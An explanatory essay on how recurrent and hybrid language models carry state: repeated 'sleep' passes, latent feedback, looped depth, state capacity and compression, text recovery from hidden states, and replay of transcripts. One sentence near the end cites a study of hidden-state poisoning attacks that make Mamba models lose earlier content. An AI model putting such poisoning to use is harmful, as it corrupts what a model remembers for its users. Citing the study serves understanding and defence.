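*Do Language Models Need Sleep?* (Lee, McLeish and colleagues, 2026) starts from a hybrid of attention and Gated DeltaNet. It calls the matrices S in the recurrent layers "fast weights", although the trained weights stay fixed. When the attention window fills up, the model rereads the text in it N − 1 times before taking in new text, making N passes in total. Each pass updates S by the usual rule. The program then deletes the KV cache, so S is all that remains of the earlier text. With N = 1, this is an ordinary hybrid whose cache is wiped at intervals.

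The method rests on the claim that a state can have plenty of room and still be useless later if the layer did too little computation to put the text into a usable form. To test this, Lee and colleagues used Rule 110, which updates each cell in a row of 0s and 1s based on its own value and those of its two neighbours. No general shortcut is known for predicting the row many steps ahead. The model read four rows of 24 cells, lost its cache after each, and then had to give the value that the first cell of each row would have after t steps. Four bits are enough to store the answers for any t, yet the ordinary hybrid got rapidly worse as t grew.

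At t = 32, the ordinary hybrid got all four answers right about 10 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent for guessing. Two passes raised this to about 20 per cent, and three or four passes raised it to more than 30 per cent. The networks all had four layers and were trained on the same number of tokens. Lee and colleagues don't claim that the ordinary hybrid could never learn the task.

The table gives the accuracy of two pretrained models on GSM-Infinite, a set of generated arithmetic word problems padded with distracting sentences. It compares a single pass with the largest number of passes tested.

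| Model | Operations in the problem | One pass | Most passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jet-Nemotron, 2 billion weights | 6 | 74.2% | 81.2% (six passes) |
| Jet-Nemotron, 2 billion weights | 8 | 35.1% | 38.8% (six passes) |
| Ouro, 1.4 billion weights | 6 | 41.9% | 61.5% (four passes) |
| Ouro, 1.4 billion weights | 8 | 21.0% | 27.2% (four passes) |

The question came before the padded text, so the model could use it to pick out relevant details as it read. In a conversation, nobody can predict which details of Mara's life will matter.

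Training passes gradients back only through S, because the program discards everything else the extra passes computed. Training compute rises roughly in proportion to N, and training can become unstable. *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* (2026), a follow-up, notes that the first experiments used tasks built to test reasoning about deleted text, which leaves open whether sleep helps models trained on ordinary web text. The follow-up applies the extra passes to the KV cache, without requiring the program to delete anything.

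### Feeding one token's result into the next

When the model drew "Yes" for Mara, the next forward pass received the word "Yes" and the cache. The program had used the top layer's output, a long vector, to compute a 0.7 chance of "Yes" and a 0.2 chance of "No", and then discarded the vector. *Latent feedback* keeps this vector and gives it to the next pass.

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, describe what the ordinary arrangement loses. The cache stores results from the lower and middle layers, but a result computed at one layer is available to later tokens only in the layers above it. Only the chosen token returns to the bottom of the network. With their vocabulary of 100,352 tokens, it can carry at most 16.6 bits, while the discarded vector has 1,536 numbers. Their design replaces the usual input, a vector e_t standing for the token, with a combination of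 that vector and the previous top-layer vector h_{t−1}:

input_t = (W^H h_{t−1}) ⊙ σ(W^G e_t)

W^H and W^G are trained matrices. The carried vector supplies the content, and the word gates it. After "Yes", the next pass can therefore take account of how likely "No" had been. *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026) gives this as a reason for feeding back the final vector, which holds more about the distribution than the sampled token does. Its design also feeds back the outputs of individual sublayers.

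With latent feedback, a transformer computes each token's cache entries partly from the vector that token received. Those entries stay in the cache, whereas Mamba overwrites its state. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026) therefore describes the state the program must keep as an ordinary KV cache plus one vector.

Training is difficult because each token now needs the finished result for the token before it, which would mean processing a text one token at a time. Wang and colleagues instead process all the tokens in parallel, over several passes. The first pass has no feedback. In each later pass, every token receives the previous token's vector from the pass before. With k passes, training covers a chain of k − 1 feedback steps, and gradients pass through all of them.

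In most of Wang and colleagues' runs, three quarters of the training used a single pass. When the rest used only two passes, the feedback loop became unstable once it ran for longer than in training. Switching 3 per cent of all batches from two passes to three kept it stable for a thousand steps. They say they don't know exactly why three passes are enough.

They trained feedback models with 1 billion weights on up to 400 billion tokens, and ordinary transformers of the same size on up to a trillion. After further training to follow instructions, the best feedback model, which read the prompt twice, solved 73.1 per cent of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. An ordinary transformer trained on the same text solved 68.4 per cent, and one trained on a trillion tokens solved 70.1 per cent. On HumanEval, a programming test, the three models scored 48.8, 44.9 and 50.0 per cent respectively.

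The extra passes meant that training that model took about 1.5 times as much compute, so the trillion-token baseline is the harder comparison. The same weights scored 68.1 per cent on GSM8K with the feedback switched off, no better than the ordinary transformer, and 70.7 per cent with feedback but only one reading of the prompt. The gain therefore came from the feedback and the second reading, not from a generally better-trained network.

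Other designs take the vector from a different place. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *T^2MLR*, argue that the most abstract processing happens in the middle layers, so they carry a vector from the end of a middle block back to its start. Theirs is also closer to a classic recurrent state, because each new vector is added to the old one and the sum is rescaled:

R_t = RMSNorm(h_t + R_{t−1})

*Latent Recurrent Transformer* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) takes a vector from a layer just above the middle of the network and feeds it into every layer, partly through the attention keys and values.

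| Design | Source of the carried vector | Where it enters | Passes during training | Largest models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Top layer | Network input | Up to 3, with gradients through all | 1 billion weights |
| Cai and colleagues | End of a middle block | Start of that block | 16, with gradients through 4 | 1 billion from scratch, 1.7 billion adapted |
| Huang and colleagues | Layer 12 of 20, or 14 of 24 | Every layer | About 2, with gradients through all | 2.1 billion weights |

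Cai and colleagues added such a channel to an existing model, SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct, and trained it briefly on mathematics. Its accuracy on GSM8K was 39.9 per cent, against 35.8 per cent for the same model with the same extra training and no channel. On the harder MATH-500 problems, it was 18.0 per cent against 12.8 per cent.

*State Stream Transformer (SST) V2* (2026) also adds a channel to a pretrained model, but carries a vector for every layer. Each layer's feedforward part transforms its vector at every step, and the whole state takes 651 kilobytes regardless of the text's length. The first version, *State Stream Transformer (SST)* (2025), added this kind of persistent state to Meta's Llama.

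### Looping over depth instead of time

Developers also use the word "recurrent" for networks that run the same layers several times on one token. The best-known is Huginn, a looped transformer of 3.5 billion weights that Geiping and colleagues introduced in 2025. *Exploration of Fast-Slow Latent Recurrence for Train-Short, Test-Long Generalization* (2026) gives the general form:

Z(n+1) = R(Z(n), C)

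C is the encoded input, R is the repeated block, and Z is a working state that starts from random values. The index n counts loops, not tokens. After the last loop, a final set of layers turns Z into a prediction. The program starts a fresh Z for each word, so the working state doesn't carry over from one word to the next.

A looped model still has a KV cache, and each loop writes its own keys and values, like a layer in a deeper transformer where some layers share weights. Looping adds computation for each token but no new path from the top of the network at one token to the bottom at the next. The extra memory in *Universal Transformers Need Memory* (2026) doesn't add such a path either, because it lasts from one loop to the next only within a single forward pass.

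Huang and colleagues compared the two kinds of recurrence in models of about 1.3 billion weights. They measured bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of text using the model's predictions.

| Model | Forward passes per generated token | Bits per byte (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 1 | 0.767 |
| Looped transformer, two loops | 2 | 0.753 |
| Looped transformer, three loops | 3 | 0.749 |
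| Latent feedback, standard training | 1 | 0.752 |
| Latent feedback, three refinement passes in training | 1 | 0.749 |

Feedback matched three loops with a third as many passes per word, and it slowed generation by 9 per cent compared with the ordinary transformer. The saving applies only when the model is in use, since the last model in the table took about four times as much compute to train as the first. When Huang and colleagues instead matched training compute in the 2.1-billion-weight model, the gain was small, from 0.699 to 0.695, or to 0.693 with more added weights.

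*Trading Depth for Time in Recurrent Transformers* (2026) combines the approaches by adding hidden "thought tokens" to Huang and colleagues' design, so the state passes through the network extra times between words.

### Does a changing state run out of layers?

Mozer and colleagues at Google DeepMind make the most general argument for recurrence over time. They consider a state that changes with each new input, s_t = f(s_{t−1}, x_t). If a transformer computes s_1 at layer 3, later tokens can use it only in layer 4 and above. So s_2 has to appear at layer 4 or higher, s_3 at layer 5 or higher, and so on until there are no layers left. Looping through the layers adds depth, but each update still needs a higher layer than the last. Latent feedback passes the state from higher layers back to lower ones, where later tokens can use it.

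Suppose the text describes Mara flipping her lamp's switch again and again without saying whether the lamp is on. A network's first layer can combine neighbouring flips in pairs, the second can combine the pairs, and so on, so 24 layers could handle 2^24 flips, or nearly 17 million. A 24-layer network that tracked one flip per layer would fail after about 24. If the text says outright that the lamp is lit or out, attention only needs to find the latest statement. The network can also track the lamp and the door separately, so that changes to one don't use up layers needed for the other.

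Mozer and colleagues acknowledge all of these shortcuts but reply that the proofs show what a network could compute, and that training may not find such solutions. They also cite an experiment by Lepori and colleagues on Gemma 2, a model with 9 billion weights. In a story about a man going fishing, the model settled on the river sense of "bank" only in its deeper layers. The shallow layers processing later words had no access to that choice, so the model made errors when a question mentioned a cash machine. Mozer and colleagues note that newer models make this mistake much less often.

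Cai and colleagues tested the argument on a problem that pairwise combining handles less efficiently. Each input rearranges five objects, and after every step the model must report the arrangement and look up its four-character code in a random dictionary given at the start. Tracking the arrangement requires a running state, while looking up the code requires exact recall. The best method transformers are known to learn for tracking needs five layers for 32 rearrangements, so a four-layer network can handle only 16 with it.

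The researchers trained three networks of equal size on sequences of up to 32 rearrangements. The network with feedback was nearly perfect at those lengths, while a four-layer transformer and a four-layer LSTM failed to learn the task even with more than twice as many training steps. This is good evidence that feedback provides something the small transformer lacked, but it doesn't show that large models run out of layers, because the researchers set the length just above what four layers can handle. The network with feedback also lost accuracy on sequences longer than those it had trained on, so it hadn't learned to track a state indefinitely.

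A recurrent state doesn't remove the problem by itself, either. Mozer and colleagues cite a proof that state-space models with linear updates can express no more than a transformer, although some extensions of DeltaNet can express more, and mixing Gated DeltaNet with attention is more expressive than either alone. The hybrid that failed on Rule 110 used this mixture, and it too needed more computation per token.

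The evidence for the argument is weaker on ordinary text. If transformers were limited mainly by the state running out of layers, feedback should have clearly beaten looping in the comparison by Huang and colleagues, since looping leaves the state climbing through the layers. Instead, the two were equal at their best. A simpler explanation is that both give the model more processing.

For a character like Mara, the most relevant results are from Wang and colleagues' tests of instruction following and creative writing. They found no significant difference when they switched the feedback on. Mozer and colleagues compare a transformer that relies on written reasoning to a reader who has to keep reminding himself how two characters in a book are related. If that were a serious handicap in fiction, the feedback should have improved the writing. But Wang and colleagues' models were small, and the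 tests didn't measure whether a character stayed consistent over a long conversation.

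## What does a compressed state lose?

A recurrent state of fixed size can't distinguish all long texts, so the exact text can't always be recovered from it. One way to measure the loss is to test how much of a conversation somebody could reconstruct from only the state and the weights.

### Two pasts, one state

Consider a recurrent state that is a single number, starting at 0, with the rule

h_t = 0.5 h_{t−1} + x_t

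The inputs 2 and 0 take the state h to 2 and then to 1. The inputs 0 and 1 take it to 0 and then to 1. Both pasts end at h = 1, which is called a *collision*, so the state doesn't show which one occurred. If the later inputs are the same, every later state will be the same too, because the rule uses only h and the next input. Any two inputs with 0.5 x_1 + x_2 = 1 end at h = 1, so infinitely many pasts share this state.

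The collision disappears if the inputs can only be 0 or 1. The sequence 1, 0, 1 then gives 0.25 + 0 + 1 = 1.25. In binary that is 1.01, and its digits are the inputs in reverse order. The state now holds every past input, as long as the number has enough digits. A standard 16-bit number has eleven significant binary digits, so inputs from more than about ten steps back are lost.

Changing the decay factor from 0.5 to 0.51 also separates the two original pasts, which then end at 1.02 and 1. But each later token multiplies the gap of 0.02 by 0.51, so after five tokens it is about 0.0007. Neighbouring 16-bit numbers just above 1 are about 0.001 apart, so rounding can erase the difference. Exact collisions are rare in this kind of arithmetic, and most of the loss comes from pasts that end up too close together to tell apart.

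A recurrent network can avoid losing tokens by storing each one separately. *Temporal Rank in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) analyses a state made of slices. At each step, the network shifts the old slices along by one and writes the new input into the free slice. If the activation function and the input matrix are both invertible, anyone with the weights can recover every input from the final state. This takes one slice per token, so the state grows with the text, as a cache does. With a fixed number of slices, the network would keep a perfect record of the most recent tokens and nothing older. *State space models can express n-gram languages* (Nandakumar, Qu and colleagues, 2023) relates the length of such a window to the eigenvalues of the matrix A, which measure how much repeated updates stretch or shrink the state. For a pure shift, the eigenvalues are all zero.

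### Recovering text from a transformer

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that transformers are almost always injective, meaning that different prompts produce different vectors at the last token. Individual parts of a transformer do merge different inputs, and many researchers had assumed that whole transformers do too.

The proof resembles the change from 0.5 to 0.51. For any two prompts, the vectors vary smoothly with the weights, and the weights that make them exactly equal have zero volume among all possible weights, so random starting weights avoid them with probability one. The proof then shows that ordinary training cannot move the weights into this set. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) adds that transformers are not invertible in the strict mathematical sense, which allows arbitrary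 vectors as inputs. Like the toy rule with 0s and 1s, they keep inputs apart because their only possible inputs are tokens from the vocabulary.

Nikolaou and colleagues then looked for collisions in real models by comparing the last-token vectors of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs. They found none. They counted two vectors as a collision if they were less than one millionth apart, and the closest two in the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B were 0.62 apart. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) also reports no exact collisions in LLaMA-3 or Qwen models, even after rounding the vectors to 8 bits.

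Nikolaou and colleagues also turned vectors back into text. Their program uses the trial-and-error search that works on a cache's first layer, but it goes through the positions in order because vectors in higher layers also depend on earlier tokens. It recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens exactly from GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model, in an average of 28 seconds. Trying tokens in random order took more than an hour. The program requires the vectors at every position in one layer, and they leave recovery from the last vector alone to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) also distinguishes between whether a unique answer exists and the harder problem of computing it.

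The theorem assumes numbers with unlimited precision. Llama-3.1-8B's last-token vector has 4,096 numbers, or 65,536 bits at 16 bits each, and a token from its vocabulary takes about 17 bits. Beyond roughly 3,900 tokens, there are more possible prompts than possible vectors, so some prompts must share a vector. The cache avoids this limit because it grows with the text. The proof relies on the model's parts being smooth functions, so it would probably also apply to most recurrent networks, whose parts are smooth too. If so, the useful difference between the designs is how much information each can store and how it uses that capacity.

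### Room for the text, and what training does with it

*Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) proves a limit on copying for any model with a fixed-size state. Suppose the model reads a random string of L tokens from a vocabulary of D and must then repeat it. Its answer depends only on its state at the end of the string. With |S| possible states, it can give at most |S| different answers to the D^L possible strings, so its chance of a correct copy is at most |S| / D^L. For example, a model with a 10-bit state has 1,024 possible states. It could in principle copy any two letters, since there are only 676 pairs, but there are 17,576 three-letter strings, and it can copy these correctly at most about 6 per cent of the time. The limit does not depend on the number of weights or the amount of computation per token.

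Real models are very far from the capacity limit. Kimi K3's matrices and the illustrative 10.5-megabyte state both have far more room than a conversation needs. The 10.5-megabyte state could hold more than 5 million tokens at 15.6 bits each. Jelassi and colleagues make the same point, and note that a model with enough room for a text may still not learn to store it.

Their experiments support this. They trained transformers and Mamba models of about 160 million weights to copy random strings of up to 300 letters. Such a string takes about 1,400 bits, which would fit in ninety 16-bit numbers. The transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as Mamba, and an LSTM did not learn the task at all. In another test, the models trained on strings of up to 50 letters and then had to copy longer ones. Mamba's accuracy dropped to zero almost as soon as the strings exceeded the training length.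 A transformer whose attention handled positions in a way suited to copying stayed almost perfect up to 1,000 letters.

The same gap appeared in models trained on ordinary text. Jelassi and colleagues compared Mamba models with Pythia, a family of transformers trained on the same data. The Mamba models were slightly better at predicting text, but even the smallest Pythia, with 410 million weights, copied passages far better than the largest Mamba, with 2.8 billion. When the words in each passage were shuffled, the largest Mamba could not copy any passage of 300 tokens. Ordinary English is repetitive and easy to compress, and shuffling removes most of that advantage. These models date from 2023, so their exact scores are a poor guide to how current models perform.

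*Interference* between stored items explains part of the problem. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) studies a task in which a model reads key-value pairs and must then return the value for one key. A simplified one-layer Mamba can do this perfectly if its width and the number of state entries per channel both equal the vocabulary size, because each key then has its own direction. For a vocabulary of 50,000, that layer would need a state of 5 billion numbers, nearly a thousand times the size of the illustrative state. Smaller models learn to compress the pairs into a shared space and decompress them when queried, which is necessary when keys overlap, as the lamp and the lantern do.

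### Which details go first

Hossain, Logan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders*, tried to reconstruct ordinary text from the state. They ran a passage through a pretrained Mamba model with frozen weights and saved the final state. A second network, initialized as a copy of the first, received only that state and was trained to reproduce the passage. They scored the reconstruction from 0 to 100 by how much its words overlapped with the original's.

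The smallest model, with 130 million weights, scored 98.6 on passages of 4 tokens, 85.0 on passages of 128 and 66.6 on passages of 256. A 256-token passage takes about 4,000 bits, far less than the state can hold. Scores at that length depended heavily on the kind of text.

| Text (256 tokens, smallest model) | Score for the rebuilt text |
|---|---|
| Web pages | 69.7 |
| Tweets in Standard American English | 65.3 |
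| The same tweets in African American Vernacular English | 59.7 |
| Mathematics problems | 41.6 |
| Random numbers | 0.5 |

Reconstructions of news reports left out 50.8 per cent of numbers for the smallest model and 22.7 per cent for a model with 1.4 billion weights. Among names, those of organisations were reconstructed least accurately. Incorrect numbers usually had most of their digits wrong, as when 42 became 57. When the input was a single repeated token, the reconstruction nearly always had the right token but had the wrong count beyond four repetitions.

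Hossain and colleagues link the losses to how often each word or number appeared in training. In a sample of Mamba's training text, each distinct number appeared about 14 times on average, while each distinct determiner, such as "the", appeared about 16,000 times. Passages that were harder for the model to predict also lost more. The state therefore seems to best preserve text that the model could almost have predicted. For Mara, it would be more likely to keep "lighthouse" and "lamp" than her boat's registration number.

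Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that some of these omissions may be failures of the second network and not of the state, so the figures may overstate the loss. A weaker decoder can recover almost nothing. In *Lost in State Space* (2026), a classifier received the final state of a Mamba model of the same size and judged whether sentences were grammatical. Its answers had zero correlation with the correct ones in all three runs. Yet Hossain and colleagues rebuilt short passages from such a state almost word for word, so the information was probably there in a form that the classifier couldn't use.

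### Deciding what to keep before its importance is clear

A recurrent layer sets how strongly it stores a token when the token arrives, whereas a transformer keeps tokens in a cache, where a later query can pick out the relevant ones. If the question comes before the text, a recurrent model should be able to answer it, because it only has to store the question and detect the answer. Jelassi and colleagues found that small recurrent models trained on such a task, with the search key placed before the text, stayed perfectly accurate on strings much longer than those in training.

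General-purpose models do worse. In *Beyond State Capacity*, Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) gave two Mamba-2 models, with 8 and 7.3 billion weights, a name followed by a phone book, then asked for that person's number. Accuracy fell as the phone book grew, although the models had to keep only ten digits. Putting the word "target" in front of the right entry more than doubled the 8-billion-weight model's accuracy on long phone books.

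Yarden and colleagues traced the failure to the step size Δ that controls Mamba's updates. They ran the model with and without the marker word "target" and copied the step sizes for the ten digits from the marked run into the unmarked one. Accuracy rose almost to the marked level, and copying in the other direction lowered it to the unmarked level. Enlarging the step sizes at those ten digits was enough to make accuracy nearly perfect. So the state had room for the number, and the rest of the network could read it out once the layers had stored it firmly.

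The network identified the entry as important too late. With the marker, a simple classifier could identify from a digit's vector that it belonged to the right entry after one or two layers. Without it, this took nearly ten layers, because the network first had to link the entry to a name from hundreds of tokens earlier. The step sizes reflected this link only some layers later, after the digits had passed through early layers that matter for storing them. Yarden and colleagues leave open whether the cause is the training or a design that computes Δ from one token's vector alone.

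The tested models have no attention layers, whereas a hybrid such as Kimi K3 could look the number up in its cache. The finding is still relevant to hybrids because their recurrent layers also have to select early what to store.

Later text can also overwrite what the state already holds. *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester, 2026) reports that some inputs make Mamba models lose earlier content.

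### Following a changing situation

To follow many stories, a reader needs to know the current situation but not every event that led to it. A recurrent state suits this when the situation is simple. For example, one bit is enough to record whether a lamp is on after a thousand flips of its switch. *State Propagation Also Satisfies* (2026) reports 100 per cent accuracy for a small recurrent model on this kind of problem, and also on counting in cycles and matching brackets.

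Tracking rearrangements of five objects, the task Cai and colleagues used to test feedback, is harder. According to *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025), any problem in a broad family of state-tracking tasks can be converted into tracking rearrangements of five or more objects, which makes this a natural test. Suppose Mara shuffles five cups. They have only 120 arrangements, so storing the current one takes fewer than 7 bits, but updating it is difficult. Mamba multiplies each number in its state by a factor of its own, and the order of such multiplications doesn't matter, since 0.9 × 0.5 equals 0.5 × 0.9. Swapping cups 1 and 2 and then cups 2 and 3, however, gives a different result from making the same swaps in the opposite order.

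*The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) shows that a state-space model can express rearrangements with a small change, which is to let the input determine the whole transition matrix so that an update can move content between entries of the state. In the paper's experiments, a single layer with this change learned rearrangements, as an ordinary recurrent network does.

A state needs more numbers to track events that are uncertain. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) points out that a linear recurrent network can follow a known sequence of rearrangements of n objects with n − 1 numbers, so four are enough for five cups. If each move happens only with some probability, tracking all the possibilities takes one number for each arrangement, or 120 for five cups. For ten cups, the figures are 9 and more than 3.6 million. A state with ample room for what has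 happened to Mara could therefore be much too small to track everything that might have happened to her.

A state can also lose information without the loss growing over time. Suppose a network records only whether the number of swaps so far is even or odd. Each new swap flips the record, so it stays correct indefinitely, but it cannot distinguish among the 60 arrangements in either class. *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* (2026) studies such classes, called cosets, which a model can track correctly without being able to recover the exact state.

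### A state that the model does not use

A state may also hold information that has no effect on the model's answers. *PNS-Bind-25M*, a 2026 release of small models with about 25 million weights each, tested this. The models read a stream of events from a simulated world one at a time and answered questions about it. The recurrent models could not look back at earlier events, so any memory had to be in the state. Alongside the learned state, they had small tables updated by exact rules.

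The researchers replaced each model's learned state with one from a different simulated history. If the state held useful memories, accuracy should have dropped sharply. Across seven models and four ways of updating the state, accuracy changed by at most 0.07 percentage points. Emptying one of the exact tables lowered accuracy by at least 60 points on the questions that relied on it. The states did hold some information, since a classifier could identify the type of the previous event from them 95 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent for always guessing the most common type. But the classifier did no better than chance at identifying the fact that a question asked about.

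In a second experiment, the researchers gave each fact its own slot, which only events about that fact could change, and let the model learn what to write there. These models correctly answered every question about a fact's latest value, compared with 26 per cent for a model with no memory. Even after more than 128 intervening events, accuracy was 99 per cent. A model with the same number of slots and weights, but no fixed link between facts and slots, depended on its state much less. Accuracy didn't improve on questions that required joining two facts.

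Kimi K3 has more than 100,000 times as many weights as these models. Each of the 25-million-weight models trained for about two hours on a single GPU, and the experiments used one benchmark. The developers say their results don't show whether a learned state would work at a larger scale. The swapping test is useful at any size, though, because it separates what a state contains from what the model does with it.

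### What a character might keep

Suppose a model with only recurrent layers is simulating Mara, and early in a long conversation the user makes fun of her late brother and she becomes curt. A slowly decaying part of the model's state might keep something like "short with this user" for thousands of tokens. The words of the insult and the brother's name, which are specific and hard to predict, could fade much sooner. If the user later asked why she was so cold, the model would have to generate a reason from whatever remained, and that reason might be plausible but unrelated to her brother. Someone with the transcript could still find the true cause.

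That is an inference, since none of these studies tested a character. Two results support it indirectly. In the reconstructions by Hossain and colleagues, common and predictable content survived best, and a general manner is more predictable than a name. The TTT-E2E model predicted text well but rarely found a hidden pass key. However, in the study of 25-million-weight models, the recurrent states kept a trace of the latest event but no lasting facts that the models could use, so a disposition might not last either.

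Mara's manner could also survive without any memory of the insult. Each curt reply goes back into the model as input, so the model may keep writing curt lines only because its recent input contains them. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by replacing her curt replies with neutral ones, running the model on the edited conversation, and checking whether her next reply was still curt. In a hybrid model, the attention layers could also attend to the insult itself while its entries stayed in the cache.

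## Can the state be recomputed from the transcript?

Someone who has the transcript of Mara's conversation can recompute the state the network was in when she answered curtly after the insult, by running the recorded tokens through the same network again. This works for recurrent networks as well as transformers, but it depends on conditions that real deployments sometimes don't meet.

### Why replay works

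Whatever the design, the carried state follows a rule of the form

s_t = f(s_{t−1}, x_t; θ)

Here s_t is everything the program carries forward after token t, x_t is the token, and θ is the weights. Assume that f always gives the same result for the same inputs. Each update uses only the weights, the previous state and the new token, so by induction s_t depends only on the weights, the starting state s_0 and the tokens up to t.

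Subramani, Bowman and Cho (2019), in *Can Unconditional Language Models Recover Arbitrary Sentences?*, write the standard recurrent network in this form and start it from zeros, although any fixed list of numbers would work. The toy rule h_t = 0.5 h_{t−1} + x_t, started at 0, always gives 1.25 for the inputs 1, 0, 1. In a transformer, s_0 is an empty cache and f adds rows to it. In a hybrid, s_t is a cache and a recurrent state, and latent feedback adds one more vector to the state.

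The state can be recomputed even when tokens are sampled at random, because the transcript contains every token drawn. A replay feeds in the recorded "Yes" instead of drawing again. It also recovers the 0.2 probability of "No", because the network computes the same probabilities during the replay.

With recurrence alone, the transcript and the weights therefore determine everything in the state. The state may be hard to read, and it may have lost some of the text, but any fact it holds about Mara must come from the transcript or the weights.

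Replaying a transcript is usually faster than generating it. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), a study of how to check that a company runs the model it advertises, reports that a network often reads existing text three to five times faster than it generates new text, because it can process many tokens in parallel. According to its developers, RWKV, a family of recurrent language models with no attention layers, has a similar parallel mode that computes the state quickly and passes it to the token-by-token mode. A model with latent feedback has to replay one token at a time.

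The proof assumes a complete transcript, a known starting state, known weights, no other inputs to the state and arithmetic that never varies.

### Deleting text but keeping the state

Programs delete text from long conversations to save memory or to remove mistakes. Suppose the insult about Mara's brother takes up 30 tokens and 2,000 more follow it. The program deletes the 30 tokens and their rows in the cache, but it leaves the 2,000 later rows unchanged, and the network computed those from text that included the insult. Replaying the shortened transcript therefore gives different rows. A recurrent state has no separate rows to remove, so the insult's contribution stays until it fades or the program reruns the text without it.

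Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *KVEraser*, call such later rows contaminated. In one test, a long filler text contained two different "magic numbers" for the same key. They deleted the earlier one after an 8-billion-weight model had read everything, then asked for the number. Rerunning the text after the deletion gave near-perfect answers, but the running time rose 17.6-fold as the text grew from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens. Dropping the deleted rows and sliding the rest into place was unreliable, and so was telling the model to ignore the passage. They then trained a small add-on that writes replacement rows into the gap to counteract the contamination. With it, the answers matched those of a full rerun almost perfectly on this test, but the cache did not match a replay of either the original text or the edited one.

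*Budgeted KV-Cache Repair for Evolving Contexts* (2026) recomputes only some of the later rows. Recomputing whole stretches of text restored answers that recomputing the same number of scattered tokens did not. *Memory as a cache* (2026) proposes a separate memory from which a program can delete a passage exactly, leaving the memory as it would be if the model had never read that passage. When models had to copy rare tokens, deleting the relevant passages cut accuracy from about 0.6 to 0.36, the level the same models reach with only the current block of text.

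The kept rows can affect a model's accuracy. In *MEMENTO*, Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained reasoning models to write their working in blocks and summarise each one. The program then deletes the block's rows but keeps the summary's rows, which the network computed while the block's rows were still in the cache. With this method, a Qwen3 model with 8 billion weights solved 66.1 per cent of the problems in a 2024 mathematics competition. When the program instead discarded the cache after each summary and recomputed it from the visible text (the prompt and the summaries), accuracy fell to 50.8 per cent.

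Part of that fall may have occurred because the model was trained only on summary rows computed with the block in view, so the recomputed rows were unfamiliar as well as less informative. Kontonis and colleagues avoided this problem in a second experiment, in which they planted a random five-digit code in one block and trained a classifier to read its digits from the cache.

| Rows the classifier read | Digits correct, 8 billion weights | Digits correct, 32 billion weights |
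|---|---|---|
| Summary of the block with the code | 65.2% | 71.2% |
| Next summary, written after the block's rows were gone | 26.7% | 23.0% |
| A summary from before the code appeared | chance | chance |

Chance accuracy is 10 per cent. The text of the summaries was unrelated to the code, so a reader could not have learned any of the code from it. The trace in the later summary was almost absent from the fourth layer and strongest in the last, which fits the way information spreads between rows in higher layers.

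An exact replay would still be possible if somebody kept the deleted blocks and a record of when the program deleted them, because the deletions would become part of f. The visible text alone isn't enough, so rows from Mara's curt replies could hold traces of an insult that no longer appears anywhere. That is a guess from the planted digits, since nobody in these studies tested for anything like a mood.

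### Starting from another conversation

When a server shares one cache among requests with the same opening, the state can still be recomputed from each transcript, because every transcript contains the shared text. Li and colleagues also describe systems, including CacheBlend and EPIC, that cache a document separately and later insert that cache into a conversation. The network computed those cached rows without the text that now comes before them. The systems compensate, for example by recomputing some of the rows, but the result may still differ from a full replay.

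A program can copy a recurrent model's final state from one conversation and start another from it. Xiao (2026) does this as a baseline in *DREAMSTATE*, starting a small RWKV model from the state left by generic text and then asking it for a story, and the new transcript contains no record of the earlier text.

How long does an inherited state last? Take one layer with a linear update, and run it twice on the same inputs from two starting states, s_0 and s′_0. Everything the inputs add is the same in both runs and cancels out, which leaves

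s_t − s′_t = A_t A_{t−1} … A_1 (s_0 − s′_0)

The difference therefore fades at the same rate as anything else in the state. With a decay factor of 0.9, almost none remains after 50 tokens, but at 0.999 more than a third remains after 1,000. A replay that wrongly starts from zeros recovers the fast-fading entries soon and the slow ones much later. In a deeper network, the inputs to the upper layers also differ, so the formula is only a rough guide there.

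Before it faded, the inherited state may also have affected the transcript. Suppose Mara starts from the state left by an angry conversation with someone else, and her first replies are curt as a result. Replaying the transcript updates the state based on those curt replies, but not on the earlier conversation.

### Tuned and generated starting states

RWKV's *State Tuning Tutorial* explains how to train a starting state while the model's weights stay frozen. The program runs the model on example texts and uses the gradient to adjust the starting state until the model predicts those texts well. This produces a small file that a user loads alongside the model, and it works only with the model used to train it. The file can shape behaviour without any prompt text.

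RWKV describes this as equivalent to "the most thorough prompt tuning". A prompt can only bring the state to values that some text produces, whereas tuning can set each number separately. The illustrative 10.5-megabyte state has room for several million tokens, so most of its possible values don't correspond to any text of a million tokens or fewer. Actual state files are of similar size. On the model-sharing site Hugging Face, cahya's *rwkv-states* includes a 10.5-megabyte file, and shoumenchougou's *RWKV-6-State-for-st* has several 32-megabyte files for a 14-billion-weight model, including one for answering questions in comic verse and another for classical Chinese.

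Developers use tuned states for role-play. *RWKV-7-G1-RolePlay-State* (2025), by the same developer, is a starting state for playing characters in Chinese or English. The user still has to write a system prompt with the character's name and description, so those details are in the transcript, while the state provides a general way of playing a part. A version from November 2025 gives shorter replies, to suit text-to-speech software, without needing an instruction in the prompt, because the developer shortened the turns in the training examples. In January 2026 the developer released complete role-play models, retrained with a different method, and reported better results from them.

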